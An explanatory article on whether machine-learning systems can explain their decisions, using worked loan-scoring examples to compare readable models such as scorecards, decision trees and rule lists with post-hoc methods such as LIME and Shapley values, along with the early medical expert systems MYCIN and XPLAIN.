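# Can Machine-Learning Systems Explain Their Own Decisions?

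## What it means for a system to explain one of its decisions

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to make what machine-learning systems do understandable to people. A machine-learning system is a program that learns its rules from past examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and American courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The people affected by these decisions often want to know the reasons for them, and sometimes have a legal right to know.

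Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning system's output to refuse a woman a $10,000 loan. She might ask what decided the outcome, what would have changed it (she may want to apply again), and whether the refusal was right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) sorts the answers into factual, actionable and normative explanations, and adds institutional explanations, which identify which person approved the judgment and who supervises it. Answering one question does not answer the others. The bank could truthfully name her debts as the deciding factor without telling her whether paying off half of them would help.

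The answer to "what decided it?" also depends on which alternative the asker has in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed work by philosophers and psychologists on how people explain things to each other, and found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they accept one or two causes as the answer. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, "a missed payment" may be enough. If she asks why it refused her but approved her brother, who also missed a payment, she needs a different answer. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) lists that kind of comparison among the questions an explanation might answer, along with what the main factors were and whether changing one of them would have changed the decision.

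All of these questions concern a single decision. In ordinary speech any clarifying information can pass for an explanation, and people explain gravity, or how to bake a cake, by giving general rules. A bank can likewise say that its system considers income, debts and payment history, and that the developers trained it on ten years of loans. This may all be true, but it doesn't tell an applicant who was refused why the system refused her. She wants an individual explanation (computer scientists usually say "local"), an account of why the system gave this output for this input. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, the same system may refuse one person because of payment history and another because of low income. The difference between general and individual explanations stops mattering only when the system is very small, because then anyone who has the full rules and her application can work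 out her case by hand.

### Causes and justifications

A justification gives the grounds on which a decision is right or permitted, and these may differ from what caused the decision. Suppose the bank's software refused the applicant because it misread her salary of $42,000 as $4,200. The misreading caused the refusal but does not justify it. Suppose instead that she defaulted on two loans last year, but the model marked her down because of her postcode. The defaults would be a respectable justification for the refusal, but they played no part in it, so a letter citing them would not describe how the bank reached its decision.

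Writers use "justification" in different ways, which causes trouble. Miller distinguishes it from explanation because a justification shows why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which starts from legal practice, treats the explanation as one part of the justification. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, apply "justification" to the model as a whole and ask whether a lender should use the model at all. That is a fair question for a regulator, but the applicant needs "justification" in the narrower sense of the grounds for refusing her.

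She needs it most if she wants to contest the refusal, which means demanding, on stated grounds, that the bank revoke it. Huang and Grote distinguish this from recourse, which aims for a better result next time. Her best grounds will often be a mismatch between the decision's cause and its justification, such as the misread salary, so she has to find out about both. Someone must also have kept the evidence, because nobody can contest a rule or an input that, in the words of *Record Sufficiency* (2026), "was never recorded".

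### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) emphasized this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* because many of their colleagues were conflating the two. The letter about the defaults is plausible but unfaithful. Conversely, "Your postcode ends in a 7" might be faithful, but hardly anyone would believe it.

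*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a subtler case, in which a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never receives a defendant's race. Race correlates with both in the American data, so an analyst could fit a second, simpler model that uses race, reproduces most of the predictions, and yields the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That explanation would be wrong, because the first model never used race. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica modelled the outputs of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history.

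People can't tell by looking at an explanation whether it reflects how the model reached its output, and an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that supposedly highlights the important words in a text, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust outputs that come with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Such explanations are most dangerous when someone acts on them as true, such as a judge who mistakes a persuasive explanation of a risk score for the real basis of the score.

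Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Researchers still disagree about how to measure it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open problem for language models.

### Four kinds of model, and how training shapes them

The model is the part of the system that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a predicted risk of default.

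Simple arithmetic can explain a decision made with a points-based scorecard. A hypothetical scorecard might give 20 points for a salary above $30,000 and 15 for five years in the same job, subtract 25 for a missed payment in the past year, and approve anyone who reaches 30. An applicant with the salary, the job and the missed payment scores 10. She can work out for herself that without the missed payment she would have scored 35 and got the loan. Real scores can be nearly this simple. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, announced a new score in March 2026 with twelve criteria instead of about 100. According to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), consumers are supposed to be able to follow the calculation.

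A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions. For a loan, the first question might be whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. If she did, the next might be whether her debts exceed a third of her income, and if they do, the lender refuses the loan. Her answers determine one path through the chart, and that path is the explanation. Scorecards and small trees are readable models, meaning that a person can follow the model's own calculation for one case without a second tool. Much of the literature calls such models "inherently interpretable". But developers often average the results of hundreds of trees, and the combined model is too large to be readable because nobody can keep hundreds of paths in mind as a reason.

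A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers coming in by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function g:

output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each step requires only school-level math, but the largest networks have billions of weights. The first layer mixes the applicant's salary with all the other inputs, and every later layer mixes the results again, so there is usually no longer a single number that represents the salary.

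A language model is a neural network that produces text. Its developers train it to predict the next word or word fragment in enormous quantities of writing, and then to follow instructions. A bank could paste in an application and ask for a decision with reasons. Unlike a scorecard, the model would give its reasons in good English, but it would produce them through the same unreadable arithmetic as the decision.

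Training sets the numbers in all four: the points, the cut-offs in the tree, the weights. The developer supplies past cases with known outcomes, say 100,000 loans and whether each borrower repaid, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the average error small:

minimise (1/n) Σ error(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the data on borrower i, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction and yᵢ is what actually happened. The formula has no term for reasons, and the data record whether each borrower repaid but not why, so two models with identical predictions are scored the same however they arrive at them. Training determines the model's calculation without favouring steps that a loan officer would recognise. Developers who want a readable model have to add that requirement themselves. Rudin describes a method for building scorecards that restricts the points to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and adds a penalty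 for every factor on the card, which favours shorter cards.

Developers do train language models on written explanations. However, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that the people who show the model what a good explanation looks like have no insight into how the model works. They can reward an explanation for being convincing, but not for describing the network accurately.

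### Too large to follow, or kept secret

Rudin distinguishes two unrelated reasons people call a model a "black box". Its function may be too complicated for any human to understand, or the company that owns it may refuse to show it. Disclosure solves only the second problem. If a bank published every weight in its neural network, an applicant still wouldn't understand the network's decision about her. A secret scorecard, however, is already understandable to the staff of the company that owns it.

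SCHUFA shows how secrecy and complexity can combine. Its new score is meant to be understandable, but in September 2026 n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) covered an investigation that found the bureau also uses scores consumers never see. One is a separate score for mortgages, and Hesse describes some of the additional scores as more complex than the public one. A consumer who forced SCHUFA to disclose them might then find them too complex to understand.

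Opacity caused by secrecy is easier to work around than opacity caused by size. To test whether race affected a loan decision, Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest giving the system the same application with only the race changed and comparing the outputs. The tester doesn't need to see inside the system, but the owner has to let her run it. The term "opaque model" is best kept for models whose calculations can be inspected in principle but are too large or tangled for a person to follow.

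### Where an explanation can come from

With a readable model, the explanation is the calculation itself. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for whether readability is built in. The readable parts must be used in the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The 25 points for a missed payment pass this test because changing them changes who gets a loan, whereas the wording of the refusal letter has no effect on the decision.

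An outside tool can produce a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model after training. One common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, perhaps a large negative one for a missed payment and a small positive one for salary. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In Huang and Grote's example, the lender would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Many of these tools build an explanation by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, without examining the model's internals.

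A language model also produces two kinds of text that might explain its decision. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it produces on the way to its answer. A self-report is the text it produces when someone asks for its reasons afterwards. Either may be faithful, but persuasiveness is no evidence of that. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) illustrates why with a hypothetical system in which a plain predictor makes the decision and a "narrator" that receives only the decision writes reasons for it. If the narrator's reasons would be just as persuasive as the language model's, persuasiveness cannot show that the model's stated reasons had anything to do with its choice.

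### Three readings of one claim

Madsen and colleagues summarize one school of researchers' view as "only models designed to be explained can be explained". This could mean several things, and some are much easier to defend than others.

(a) Some models yield no explanation at all unless they are designed to. On this reading, nobody could give any account, good or bad, of why a particular applicant got a particular result. A single working tool would refute this for a given model, even if the tool's output were rough. Poor record-keeping would support it. A doctor who gave no reasons at the time can usually supply some later, but AI systems, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe, do not automatically store information about their decisions, so somebody has to decide in advance to keep the inputs.

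Unless they are designed to be explained, some models yield only unfaithful explanations, which misstate how the models reach their decisions. Rudin comes close to this view, arguing that an explanation that completely matched the original model would equal it and make it unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. But that argument concerns explanations of the whole model, and an explanation of one decision only has to be right about one applicant. The conclusion also depends on how strictly faithfulness is defined. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strict faithfulness will probably never be achieved, and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or type of input.

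(c) Some models, unless designed for it, yield no explanation whose faithfulness the design guarantees. On this reading, an outside tool or the model's own text may still give the true reasons, perhaps most of the time. But the bank that sends out the letter cannot tell from how it got the explanation whether it is faithful, and has to check some other way. Designers must also show that their guarantee holds. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a component of many language-processing networks that assigns weights to words. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later tests cast doubt on their faithfulness.

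## Models whose decisions can be read off directly

Depending on the kind of model, a person may read off a list of points, a path through a chart, one rule out of several, or a few similar past cases.

### Points that add up

A scorecard is a small linear model, meaning one that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who reaches 60:

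score = 60 + 2 × income (thousand euros) − debt ratio (%) − 10 × missed payments

An applicant earns €24,000, has debts worth 40% of her income and has missed two payments. Her score is 60 + 48 − 40 − 20 = 48, so the lender refuses her.

This sum doesn't yet show which input caused the lender to refuse her the loan. Income adds points for everybody and debt subtracts points for everybody who has any, so the lender has to compare her with someone. A reference applicant who earns €30,000, has a debt ratio of 30% and has never missed a payment scores 60 + 60 − 30 − 0 = 90, 42 points more than she does.

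| Input | Applicant | Reference | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Income (thousand euros) | 24 | 30 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 40 | 30 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Total | 48 points | 90 points | 42 |

The three losses add up to exactly 42. This works for any linear model, because a change in one input moves the score by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. If x is the applicant, r the reference applicant and w the weights, then

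score(r) − score(x) = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − xᵢ)

and each term in the sum belongs to one input. To get ranked reasons, the lender sorts the terms by size: missed payments, then income, then debt.

American lenders need such a list for the adverse action notice, the statement of principal reasons they owe a refused applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, describes two acceptable methods of choosing the reasons in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. The bureau adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

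The choice between these methods can change the reasons. Suppose applicants who only just pass earn €22,000 on average, with a debt ratio of 34% and one missed payment, which gives 60 points. Compared with them, our applicant loses 10 points for missed payments and 6 for debt, but gains 4 for income. Low income was her second reason in the first comparison, but it isn't a reason in this one. Both lists are faithful, but they answer different questions, as one would expect from Miller's work on contrasts.

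She can also read off what would have changed the decision. She needed 12 more points, so an income of €30,000 or a debt ratio of 28% would have been enough. With one fewer missed payment, she would have scored 58 and still been refused, even though missed payments top both lists.

Credit scoring often uses logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs, s, and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models this way and gives interpretability as a reason. Each input adds an exact amount to s, but its effect on the probability depends on the other inputs, because the same change in s moves the probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. Lenders who want exact reasons therefore take them from s.

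An additive model replaces the fixed weights with curves. The debt curve might stay flat up to 35% and then fall steeply, which no single weight could reproduce. To explain a decision, the lender reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and at the reference value, and the differences again add up to the whole gap between the two scores. Developers often gain accuracy by adding terms for pairs of inputs, but *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) notes that these terms make the model less transparent. If low income and high debt together lower the score by an extra 8 points, the model doesn't determine how many of those points are due to income. The lender can still give an accurate explanation by reporting the combination as one reason.

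### Paths, rules and similar cases

An applicant's path through a decision tree correctly records the calculation, but it can include conditions that made no difference to the decision. Suppose a tree first checks whether the applicant has missed a payment and then, on both branches, whether her debts exceed a third of her income. It refuses everyone whose debts are above that limit and applies further checks only to the rest. If an applicant has missed a payment and has large debts, her path is recorded as "missed a payment, debts above a third, refused", even though she would also have been refused with a perfect payment record.

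A tree that tested debts first would avoid the problem, but choosing a better tree does not always work. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved that even a tree of the smallest possible size can have paths with far more conditions than are needed to justify the decision. They found superfluous conditions in example trees from textbooks and in trees from several learning algorithms, including ones that search for the best small tree. They also give fast algorithms for removing these conditions. A lender who wants the shortest correct reason can use one of them, but decision trees are promoted as models that don't need a second tool to explain them.

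A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the computer checks in order, stopping at the first that applies. For example:

1. If the applicant went bankrupt in the past three years, refuse.
2. If she earns over €50,000 and has missed no payments, approve.
3. If her debt ratio is above 35%, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

The applicant with the €24,000 income has never been bankrupt, so rule 1 doesn't apply to her. Rule 2 doesn't either, and she fails at rule 3 because her debt ratio is above 35%. A full explanation has to include the earlier rules, because someone with the same debt ratio, a higher income and no missed payments would have passed at rule 2. That is easy with three rules but would be very tedious if the twentieth rule decided the case.

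Other models apply many rules at once and add up their weights. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three such methods on five datasets and describes how readable rules can combine into a prediction that is hard to trace. Two rules about the same inputs may apply to the same person but have opposite effects on the prediction, so neither rule alone shows how the model treats those inputs. Rules with different cut-offs may also overlap, such as one for debts above 30% and another for debts above 40%, which leaves no single boundary.

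Nearest-neighbour methods compare a new case with past ones instead of using rules or weights of this kind. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes the simplest version, in which the computer finds the most similar past case and gives the same answer. A lender might use the five past borrowers most similar to an applicant and refuse her because four of them defaulted. She can then look at those four cases (with the names removed) and object that one of the borrowers had lost his job and she hasn't lost hers.

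She can't tell from the cases why they count as similar, because that depends on a distance formula that somebody had to choose. If the formula measures income in euros and adds up the differences, a €500 gap in income will outweigh any difference in missed payments. So a complete explanation has to include the formula as well as the neighbours.

### Readable in form only

Rudin argues for using readable models in high-stakes decisions, but belonging to one of these families doesn't make a model readable. Lipton separates two properties that people tend to run together. A model is "simulatable" if a person can take the inputs and the weights and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is "decomposable" if each input, weight and step makes sense on its own. (He also discusses whether people understand the training algorithm, which is of little use to someone who wants to know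 why she was refused.)

A model can be easy to simulate without having understandable parts, and vice versa. A scorecard with three inputs called V1, V2 and V3 is easy to work through by hand, but nobody can say what the points are for. A tree with 4,000 branches might consist entirely of plain questions about income and debt and still be far too big to take in.

Large trees are harder to interpret because any one path is only a small part of the tree. Lipton points out that the number of branches can grow much faster than the length of a path. If a tree splits evenly, twelve yes-or-no questions are enough to reach any of 4,096 end points. The applicant could easily follow her twelve answers, but she couldn't tell from them alone what decided her case. Some of the twelve conditions may have been irrelevant, and to find out which, she would have to look through the thousands of branches she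 didn't take.

This is why developers who want readable models limit their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares current models using Lipton's categories, caps the depth of its decision trees for this reason. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules.

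A linear model with 500 inputs has a different problem, because its score still splits exactly, but into 500 contributions. If the applicant's 42 lost points were spread across all of them, the four largest might account for only a few points, and a letter listing those four would leave most of the loss unexplained.

Correlated inputs make things worse, because the training data may not determine how to divide the weight between them. Suppose the lender's formula includes both annual and monthly income, each in thousands of euros. Weights of 2 for annual income and 0 for monthly income produce the same scores as weights of 5 and −36, because annual income is always twelve times monthly income. Our applicant loses 12 points for annual income compared with the reference applicant under the first version, while under the second she loses 30 and gets 18 back for earning less per month. The second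 version would put annual income at the top of her list of reasons, above missed payments, and would also imply that a low monthly income helped her. Each list correctly reports its own formula, even though both formulas lead to the same decision.

Milder versions of this problem are common when a model's inputs overlap. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A weight has meaning only relative to the other inputs in the model, so a lender who tells an applicant one weight without the rest may mislead her.

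### Testing clear models on people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether people benefit from seeing a model's workings, with 3,800 participants recruited online and the main hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its weights and prediction or the prediction alone. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

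The two-input model was simple enough to memorise: $350,000 for each bathroom, plus $1,000 for each square foot, minus $260,000.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then faced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, four groups guessed what a model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group had no model. People who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its output best, while those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst, behind even people who saw no weights.

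Being able to predict the clear, simple model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-input model with hidden weights. They should have followed it more closely, since its predictions were on average more accurate than their own.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives $1,516,000. An alert buyer would see that the model overvalues bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, even though the weights ought to make the error easier to notice. If seeing the weights made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about three times in a thousand. The second experiment, with 750 new people and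 prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people had to estimate every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights no longer did worse than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference among those who saw it.

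These participants were laypeople pricing apartments with one linear model, and loan officers or judges might do better. But a loan officer who looks at a hundred files a day is in much the same position as the participants and could easily miss an unusual one. The applicant has only one file to check and knows it well, so she'll notice if the scorecard wrongly shows her income as €2,400.

The way the researchers chose their test cases is also evidence in favor of clear models. They could see that the formula overvalued bathrooms, so they could pick apartments it would get wrong. They say this would have been much harder with a model they couldn't read.

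### MYCIN and the missing reasons

Computer scientists ran into a different limit of readable models decades earlier. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University in the 1970s, diagnosed serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It was an expert system, meaning that its builders wrote down specialists' knowledge as several hundred if-then rules and did not train it on past cases.

Its explanations grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on the project's history, one of the developers had added a command that displayed, in code, the rule the program was working on. His colleagues realised that doctors could use the command too if it displayed the rule in English.

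*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reproduces a session in which a program prompts a doctor to enter whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays a rule that uses the answer to work out whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. The doctor types WHY again and learns that this bears on whether the patient has been taking steroids. A third WHY displays the rule behind the whole line of questioning: if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is on steroids, then certain organisms are more likely to be the cause, with *E. coli* given a certainty of 0.4.

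These explanations were faithful because the program displayed the rule it was running. Clancey expected it to be straightforward to build GUIDON, a program for tutoring medical students, on top of MYCIN's rules, but he found that the rules weren't enough to answer the students' questions.

One rule in MYCIN was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN didn't include this reason because it could withhold the drug correctly without it. A student who asked why would be shown only the rule. A doctor needs to know the reason to judge when to break the rule, for instance if the child will die without the drug.

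The explanations also left out the reason for the order of the questions. Sometimes the order followed a specialist's strategy that nobody had written down. Often there was no strategy, because the program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order. It could ask about alcohol before steroids simply because one rule had a lower number.

William Swartout ran into the same problem with a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too large. *XPLAIN* (1983) compares such programs to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The old program could translate its code into English and report that it had set the "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high, but it couldn't give the reason high calcium called for a smaller dose. When Swartout had medical students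 and junior doctors try the program in 1979, requests for this sort of reason were one of the main kinds of question they asked.

The programmers had known the answer when they wrote the code, but they had not put it in the program. Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the program itself and kept a record of its reasoning. He gave it two bodies of knowledge. One contained medical facts: high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make the heart more likely to beat from the wrong place, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. The other contained general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug if the patient has a condition that makes it more dangerous.

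XPLAIN started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it down into smaller and smaller steps. At the step of anticipating poisoning, it searched the facts for conditions that fitted the principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote an instruction for each. It stored the facts and the principle alongside the instructions. A doctor who asked why the finished program requested a potassium reading would then get the medical reason: low potassium and digitalis both increase the same danger, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low.

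This record shows how an instruction came about, but it doesn't guarantee that the medicine is right. Clancey came to a similar view of his own work. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he writes that in the 1970s he and his colleagues had seen a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He now saw it as a rationale that helps later readers interpret and improve the rule.

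XPLAIN also depended on people who already knew the reasons and could write them down. No such person sets the points in a scorecard trained on past loans, so there is no reasoning to record for why a missed payment counts for 10 points. The CFPB's rules allow for this. A lender whose scoring system counts the age of the applicant's car must disclose "age of automobile" as a reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear.

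In medicine, it can be dangerous to see a pattern in a model without knowing what caused it. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. Those patients had in fact survived more often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A doctor reading the model could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but she would need to learn about the treatment from another source to realise that sending asthmatics home because of the prediction could kill them.

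## Explanations computed after the decision

A lender whose model is too big to read can still produce reasons by running a separate calculation on the finished model. These calculations are easiest to follow on a model small enough to check by hand, so suppose the lender with the three-input scorecard adds one rule. An applicant now loses a further 20 points if her debt ratio is above 35% and she has missed any payment:

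score = 60 + 2 × income (thousand euros) − debt ratio (%) − 10 × missed payments − 20 (only if debt ratio > 35% and missed payments > 0)

The applicant who earns €24,000, owes 40% of her income and has missed two payments now scores 28 instead of 48. She still needs 60.

The new rule makes the model non-additive, because she loses the 20 points only if she has both the debt and the missed payments. A neural network can contain thousands of such interactions, too many for anyone to list. So we will assume that the lender can't read this formula either, and can only enter applications and see the scores.

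### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It imitates the opaque model with a small linear one, but only in the neighbourhood of a single case:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
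2. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that uses only a few inputs to the weighted results, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, z runs over the copies, π(z) is the weight of a copy and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

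LIME requires only the ability to run the model. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction made by a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while a large image network took about ten minutes. They claim that the result has "local fidelity", meaning that g behaves like f near this case. The coefficients may be wrong for the next applicant, and they don't describe how f computed its output.

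Somebody also has to decide how close the copies should be to the applicant. Suppose the lender varies only her debt ratio and, for simplicity, weights all copies equally. If the copies have debt ratios between 36% and 44%, the score falls by 1 point for each percentage point of debt, and LIME reports a slope of −1. If they have ratios of 32%, 36%, 40%, 44% and 48%, the copy at 32% does not get the 20-point penalty, and the best straight line has a slope of −2. Debt now looks twice as important, although the model and the applicant are the same. This line also gives the applicant 32 points, when her real score is 28.

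Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and showing the user that figure along with the explanation.

### Dividing the gap between two scores

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that knows what profit it would make with any group of its employees at work. The company pays each employee the average amount by which profit rises when she joins a group.

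To apply this to a loan, treat the inputs as the employees and the score as the profit. An input that has "joined" takes the applicant's value, and one that hasn't takes the value of a reference applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

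The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The second bracket is therefore the change in score when input i switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

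In practice, this means changing the reference applicant's inputs to the real applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in score that each input produces. The earlier reference applicant, with an income of €30,000, a debt ratio of 30% and no missed payments, still scores 90, which is 62 more than our applicant. Lowering the income always lowers the score by 12 points, so income gets −12. Raising the debt ratio to 40% lowers the score by 10 points if the missed payments have not yet been added, but by 30 if they have, because it then triggers the penalty. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so debt gets the average, −20. Adding the missed payments likewise lowers the score by 20 or 40 points, so they get −30. The three shares add up to −62, the whole gap.

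In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo developed this method for explaining refusals. Three inputs require eight runs of the model, one for each combination of the two applicants' values. Each further input doubles that number, so 20 inputs require about a million runs, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable. Beyond that, software usually samples some of the orders or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. These shortcuts require access to the model itself, while the general method only requires the ability to run it.

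Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a mathematical argument for dividing the gap this way. They show that, among explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, absent inputs must get zero, and an input's number must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs. LIME's usual settings can violate the first condition, as the 32 points above illustrate.

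### The choice of reference

The theorem applies only once someone has defined what it means for an input to be absent. Sundararajan and Najmi list many definitions and find that they give such different results that the uniqueness of the Shapley value loses its meaning. In Baseline Shapley, one defines absence by choosing the reference applicant.

Suppose the lender changes only the reference applicant, to one with a debt ratio of 38% who scores 82. A third possible reference is the average of the applicants who only just passed the original scorecard. This average still scores exactly 60.

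| Input | Against (30, 30, 0), score 90 | Against (30, 38, 0), score 82 | Against (22, 34, 1), score 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −12 | −12 | +4 |
| Debt ratio | −20 | −2 | −26 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −40 | −10 |
| Total | −62 | −54 | −32 |

Debt is the second reason and income the third in the first column, but the order is reversed in the second. Income lowers the score by 12 points in both columns, while debt's contribution drops from 20 points to 2 because the new reference applicant is already over the 35% limit. Raising her debt ratio from 38% to 40% lowers her score by 2 points and can't trigger the penalty by itself, so the missed payments account for the whole 20-point penalty. In the third column, the reference applicant already has a missed payment, so debt triggers the penalty every time and becomes the main reason for the refusal.

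All three columns are arithmetically correct, but each explains the score of 28 relative to a different reference. *The Explanation Game*, a 2019 paper on Shapley methods, therefore argues that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately, whereas existing software treats it as a technical detail. A lender would be tempted to pick the reference that produces the least embarrassing list.

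Some references are easier to defend than others. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use a reference at or near the best possible values, and suggest that something like the median would be more reasonable. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that a refusal notice should compare the applicant with someone close to the approval line, because it has to explain why the lender refused her rather than approving her. That favours the third column. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, an October 2026 paper on a common type of tree-based model, notes more generally that shares can add up perfectly even when the reference is inappropriate.

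Setting everything to zero is not neutral, because someone with no income, no debts and no missed payments would score exactly 60 and get the loan. Compared with that person, our applicant gains 48 points from her modest income. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a man's sex gets a share of 0 if the data record men as 0 and −10 if the data record men as 1, although the predictions are identical.

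Many tools average over many people instead of using a single reference. The common "marginal" version draws the missing values from the data without regard to the applicant's other values. A "conditional" version draws them from people who resemble her on the inputs already in place. This avoids bizarre combinations, but it spreads credit among correlated inputs, including ones the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a diabetes-progression model that did not use seven of its ten inputs, and the conditional version still gave those seven non-zero shares, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

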